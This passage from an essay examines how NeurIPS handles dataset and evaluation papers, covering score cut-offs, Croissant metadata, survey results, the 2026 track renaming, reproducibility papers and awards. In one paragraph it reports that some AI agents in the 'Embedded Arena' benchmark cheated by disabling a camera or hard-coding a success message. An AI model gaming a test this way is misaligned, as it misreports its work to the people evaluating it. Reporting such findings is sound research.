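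Dataset papers averaged 4.25. For illustration, suppose their standard deviation was 0.5, and main-track papers averaged 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8. If scores in both tracks followed a bell curve, accepting the top quarter of each would put the cut-off at about 4.34 in the main track and 4.59 in the dataset track. A dataset paper averaging 4.5 would be rejected, while a main-track paper with the same score would be accepted. Using the main track's cut-off for both would admit 43% of the dataset papers. That would be fairer if the dataset papers really were better, but less fair if their reviewers were just more generous.

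### Ranking instead of scoring

Bunched scores also cause a practical problem, because very large numbers of the almost 2,000 submissions tie. When three reviewers give whole numbers, a paper's average can only move in steps of a third, so a paper near the 2025 average would have 4, 4.33 or 4.67.

The chairs therefore asked the senior area chairs to rank the papers in their batches after discussing them with the area chairs. The 41 senior area chairs had about 49 papers each on average. In 2024 they had explained their rankings in a live meeting, but in 2025 they filled in a form and had to describe in detail the merits of any paper that scored below the track average of 4.25.

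The written explanation probably helps an unglamorous dataset with lukewarm reviews, because someone senior has to say what it is good for. But ranks from different batches aren't comparable, because the tenth-ranked paper in a strong batch may be better than the fifth in a weak one. Ranking also gives one person's taste more influence over a decision that the chairs called highly subjective. They wanted accepted papers to be correct, scientifically relevant and impactful, and admitted that they still needed to explain these criteria better to the people applying them.

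### Croissant and the hosting rules

Dataset papers now face a higher bar than method papers in one respect, because the data must also pass inspection. In 2025 NeurIPS began requiring authors to host new datasets in lasting public repositories and describe them in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format.

A Croissant file can give general facts about a dataset, such as its name, licence and web address. It can also list the dataset's files and describe the records inside them, including which column holds the label. Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Dataverse generate the file automatically. The conference's software uses it to check that the data are accessible and to find missing information, then gives reviewers a report.

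In a later review of 2025, the NeurIPS organisers reported that more than 80% of accepted papers used a handful of platforms, including those four, and 13% used their own or custom-built hosting. Using established platforms should reduce the number of datasets that disappear, but it also makes the field more dependent on a few hosts, some of them commercial. A free service can end suddenly, as Papers with Code did when Meta closed it in 2025.

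Of the first submissions, 11.9% lacked licence information, 4.9% lacked a description and 3.5% lacked a web address. Very few authors used Croissant's optional Responsible AI metadata extension to record how they collected the data, what biases they knew of and whether any of the content was sensitive.

The chairs made a minimum set of these fields compulsory for 2026. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) offers authors an online editor to fill them in and a program to check the result. Authors will probably comply, at least formally, because Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that they tend to supply what a venue explicitly asks for.

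Authors can also no longer delay releasing their data for up to a year. In 2026 they had to submit the full dataset in its final form on 6 May, the same day as the paper, and NeurIPS warned that it could reject a paper without review if reviewers couldn't access the data. Authors could keep the data private during review by sharing a special link, but had to make them public by the deadline for the final version of the paper. If they changed the data in a way that invalidated the reviews, NeurIPS could remove the paper from the conference.

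These rules make datasets more useful, but they add work that an algorithmic paper with no new data doesn't require. If they added a month to the 12-month dataset project in the earlier example, and the paper had a 25% chance of acceptance, the expected yield would fall from 0.021 to 0.019 accepted papers per month. This modest loss is smaller than the effect of the fall in acceptance rates between 2023 and 2024.

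### What authors and reviewers reported

The organisers surveyed authors and reviewers after announcing the 2025 decisions, and 851 authors and 155 reviewers replied. NeurIPS reported that 58% of authors agreed that the new requirements had led to fairer or more thorough reviews, 15% saw little effect, and 25% thought the quality of reviewing needed to improve. Hosting went smoothly for 82%. The 16% who had trouble mostly blamed very large datasets, upload limits, or platforms that became unreliable near the deadline.

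When they answered, authors already knew whether their papers had been accepted, which probably affected their opinion of the reviewing. The published figures don't separate accepted authors from rejected ones.

The dissatisfied quarter complained about reviewers who barely responded to authors' replies, reviewers who relied on AI-generated feedback, and an emphasis on new methods over real-world impact. Wagstaff made the last complaint in 2012, and it is surprising in a track founded for papers that might have no new method. NeurIPS did not report how many of the about 210 dissatisfied people raised it. Aligning the two tracks may have contributed to the problem, since they worked together to recruit reviewers, and some of those reviewers may have brought the main track's habits with them.

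Among the reviewers, 77% found the datasets easy to access and about 10% had difficulties. More worryingly, 11% judged the submission on the paper alone, without inspecting the data.

That is only about 17 people, and fewer than 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers answered the survey. Those who did were probably more conscientious than average, so the true share could well be higher. Even at 11%, if reviewers behaved independently, about 30% of papers with three reviewers would have had at least one who never looked at the data. All three would have skipped it for only about one paper in 750. But two reviewers who judged only the writing may outvote a careful one, and a fault like the garbled codes in the German credit data is visible only to someone who opens the files and compares them with the original documentation.

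The automated reports helped with routine checks. About 70% of reviewers found them useful, and a similar share said the checklist made them more efficient. Finding reviewers with the right expertise is harder. A dataset of heart scans, for example, needs one reviewer who understands data collection and another who understands cardiology, and the organisers acknowledged that their pool was too narrow for the range of subjects. They also lacked an agreed way to judge a dataset's impact, because a dataset doesn't come with a score as an algorithm does, and its value depends on how people later use it. One idea for the future was a "demonstrated impact" section that would connect a dataset's features to evaluation results.

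### The 2026 renaming

NeurIPS adopted a version of that idea the next year, when it renamed the track the Evaluations and Datasets Track. It said that disagreements in machine learning often come from differences in how researchers test their systems, so evaluation deserves study in its own right. It defined evaluation broadly, to include user studies, simulators, audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as well as datasets and benchmarks.

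The new criteria have two main parts, and they affect dataset makers very differently.

Under the first, authors don't have to introduce a new model or "beat a baseline", and negative results are welcome. NLP conferences had been giving reviewers similar advice since 2020, but NeurIPS wrote it into the track's scope.

The second asks more of people who release data. They have to state which claims the dataset can support, under what assumptions, and with what limits. In an invented example, a team releasing chest scans from three hospitals might write that the scans can test whether a program finds pneumonia in adults, assuming the radiologists labelled them correctly, but not whether the program would work on children. That would help anyone who later used the scans. NeurIPS (2026) tells its reviewers, "Datasets-as-endpoints don't meet the bar on their own." A very large collection released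 without specifying any problem would probably fall outside the track's scope.

For training data, NeurIPS requires authors to show that the data improve something measurable, such as accuracy, fairness or privacy, and rules out submissions that offer only the "potential" for improvement. In practice, a team will often have to train one model with the new data and another without them, then compare the two. The model trained with the new data doesn't need to beat the best published system, but the requirement still brings back a milder form of the performance contest that the track was meant to avoid, and it favours teams that can afford the computing.

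### Where the organisers draw the line

The wider definition made it harder for authors to choose a track. NeurIPS helped by assigning five existing papers to tracks as if they were new submissions.

| Existing paper | Main contribution | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2009 | A dataset, with its value shown on three tasks | Evaluations and Datasets |
| A study of health AI, 2025 | Negative results from experiments | Evaluations and Datasets |
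| A theory of fairness to individuals, 2011 | A new measure of fairness | Evaluations and Datasets |
| A proof about fairness in risk scores, 2016 | Several fairness criteria can't all hold at once | Main track, as a negative result |
| A ten-day weather forecasting system, 2023 | A new application of neural networks | Main track, as use-inspired work |

The ImageNet example is the least controversial. It shows that a dataset for training and testing still belongs in the renamed track if its makers demonstrate a use for it. But such a demonstration may reveal little about the dataset's future importance. The three tasks in the 2009 paper did not indicate how much ImageNet would matter to neural networks three years later.

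The two fairness papers are harder to tell apart because both are mainly theoretical. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined fairness to individuals and gave an algorithm for achieving it. The organisers put their paper in the Evaluations and Datasets Track because a definition of fairness is a way of measuring systems, but they admitted that such a paper could reasonably go to the main track. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved an impossibility result without experiments, so their paper went to the main track.

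In ambiguous cases, NeurIPS tells authors to choose the track whose criteria they want reviewers to apply. A team that tests language models on legal work, with lawyers judging the answers, could submit to either track, depending on whether it presents the test as its contribution or as support for a new legal model. Authors can't switch tracks later, so they have to guess which reviewers will like the paper more.

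Some evaluation work evidently still goes to the main track. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, counted 7,896 main-track papers that year, about 50% more than in 2025. *Embedded Arena*, one of the papers they recommended, gives AI agents a real microcontroller and asks them to fit an image-recognition program onto it. With one well-known program, no attempts succeeded when the agents learned only whether each had passed or failed, but 27.5% succeeded when the agents had readings from the chip. Some agents cheated by switching off the camera or hard-coding a success message. The paper is at least as much a test of agents as a new method, though its subtitle presents it as research on optimisation.

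### Who gains and who may lose

The biggest winners are probably people who check other people's work. NeurIPS asked authors in the renamed track to choose one of eight contribution types, and told reviewers what originality could mean for each. The types include:

- audits of datasets, which can be original because they use a new procedure for finding faults
- stress tests and reproductions of earlier evaluations, which can be original because they show where an accepted test fails
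- evaluation tools and platforms, which need a design that goes meaningfully beyond what already exists
- new datasets, which can be original in their subject, the tasks they cover or the way the makers collected them, as long as this makes new claims about AI systems possible

COLING's organisers did something similar in 2018, and Rogers and Augenstein wanted other conferences to copy it. NeurIPS differs in that it treats the types as guidance and keeps one set of general criteria. Ulrike Groemping's correction of the German credit data now has an obvious category, whereas it could have looked like routine maintenance in an ordinary review.

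Platform builders gain less, because they can submit a paper about a new platform but nothing in the list rewards them for keeping an old one running. Tools papers must also be anonymous, which is awkward when thousands of people already use the platform under its own name.

Labellers gain very little. Reviewers of user studies must check that the authors have confirmed fair pay for participants. The reviewers' checklist for new datasets covers metadata, access and anonymity but not pay, although NeurIPS's general code of ethics applies to both kinds of paper.

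People who collect data before anyone knows exactly how it will be used are the most likely to lose out. A group that records 5,000 hours of speech in a neglected language may have good reason to expect that others will find uses for it, but it now has to choose a use, run the experiments and write down the limits, or publish elsewhere. Cora, the network of computer science papers, dates from 2000 but became a benchmark only with a 2003 paper. That paper would fit the 2026 criteria very well, but the raw collection might not.

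The criteria also conflict with Yoo and colleagues' proposal to give separate credit for driving recordings and for their labels. Reviewers who follow the 2026 guidance could easily reject recordings presented as an end in themselves, without an evaluation, so the group that made them would have to wait for another group's labels or label the recordings itself.

There is a good case for the stricter rule. Most datasets attract few users, reviewers can't judge a collection without knowing its purpose, and authors who have to name a use may notice that their data don't suit it. The rule may also affect fairly few people. In 2025, before it existed, 84% of the accepted papers introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. But that figure covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't show how many plain data releases reviewers had rejected or how many researchers had stopped submitting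 them.

Dataset papers could also lose places more gradually, through competition within the track. Suppose the track receives 2,000 ordinary submissions and accepts 25%, or 500. Then 400 evaluation papers move over from the main track, and half of them are strong enough to be accepted. If the overall rate stays at 25%, the track accepts 600 papers, which leaves 400 places for the original 2,000. Their acceptance rate falls to 20%, even though nobody has become more hostile to datasets and the published rate hasn't changed. NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published the 2026 track's acceptance rate by early December, and readers couldn't detect such a shift from that rate without a breakdown by contribution type.

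### A track for reproducing results

In 2026 NeurIPS also gave official status to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. Joelle Pineau had started it at ICLR in 2018, inviting researchers to pick a paper, try to reproduce it and report what happened. University courses adopted it as an exercise. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), which announced the new status, says that the field's emphasis on novelty gives such studies little reward because they offer no new architecture, dataset or record score. New datasets were themselves among the neglected kinds of work when the dataset track opened in 2021, but the announcement lists them with the contributions that count as novel.

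The new status is more limited than the dataset track's. A paper must first be accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews submissions year-round. The challenge's committee then checks that it suits the track. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026), which describes the arrangement as an experiment, authors present only at the Sydney site, one of three that year, and their papers are not included in the NeurIPS proceedings. Dataset papers in 2021 were likewise presented at the conference but left out of its main proceedings volume. Reproducibility papers do at least appear in an established journal, and NeurIPS gives them an audience.

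MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, compared with 7,896 in the main track. In two cases, two of the 16 examined the same original paper. The best-paper award went to a study that used AI agents to audit the code behind NeurIPS 2025 papers. Another prize went to a critique of a method for generating text with language models. Two of its three authors, Rylan Schaeffer and Joshua Kazdan, had argued in 2025 for a conference track devoted to refutations, and the MLRC track gave them part of what they had asked for.

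ACL 2023 accepted reproduction studies at an unusually high rate but received very few, so hostile reviewers are probably not the main reason for the small number. The chance to present a poster in Sydney gives researchers fairly little incentive to attempt more.

### Awards in 2025 and 2026

Prizes give a little more evidence of the dataset track's standing. NeurIPS (2025) announced four best papers and three runners-up, and one of the best papers came from the Datasets and Benchmarks Track. The chairs of the main track and the dataset track nominated the members of the award committees.

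In 2026 each track's chairs chose their own winners, so nobody had to decide whether the best dataset paper was better than the best algorithm paper. Candidates in the Evaluations and Datasets Track were more likely to win something, mostly because of its two runner-up prizes. About 7% of them (one of 15) won the top award, compared with 5% in the main track (four of roughly 85), but there were too few winners for that difference to mean much.

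A paper about data work won a best paper award in the NeurIPS main track. Timm Haucke and colleagues studied wildlife surveys in which cameras and microphones record far more than ecologists can check by hand. Their method picks out the recordings for which an expert's label would most improve the estimate of where a species lives, so the survey needs fewer checks. Like the ImageNet team's 2014 labelling method, this data work earned main-track credit as a new method.
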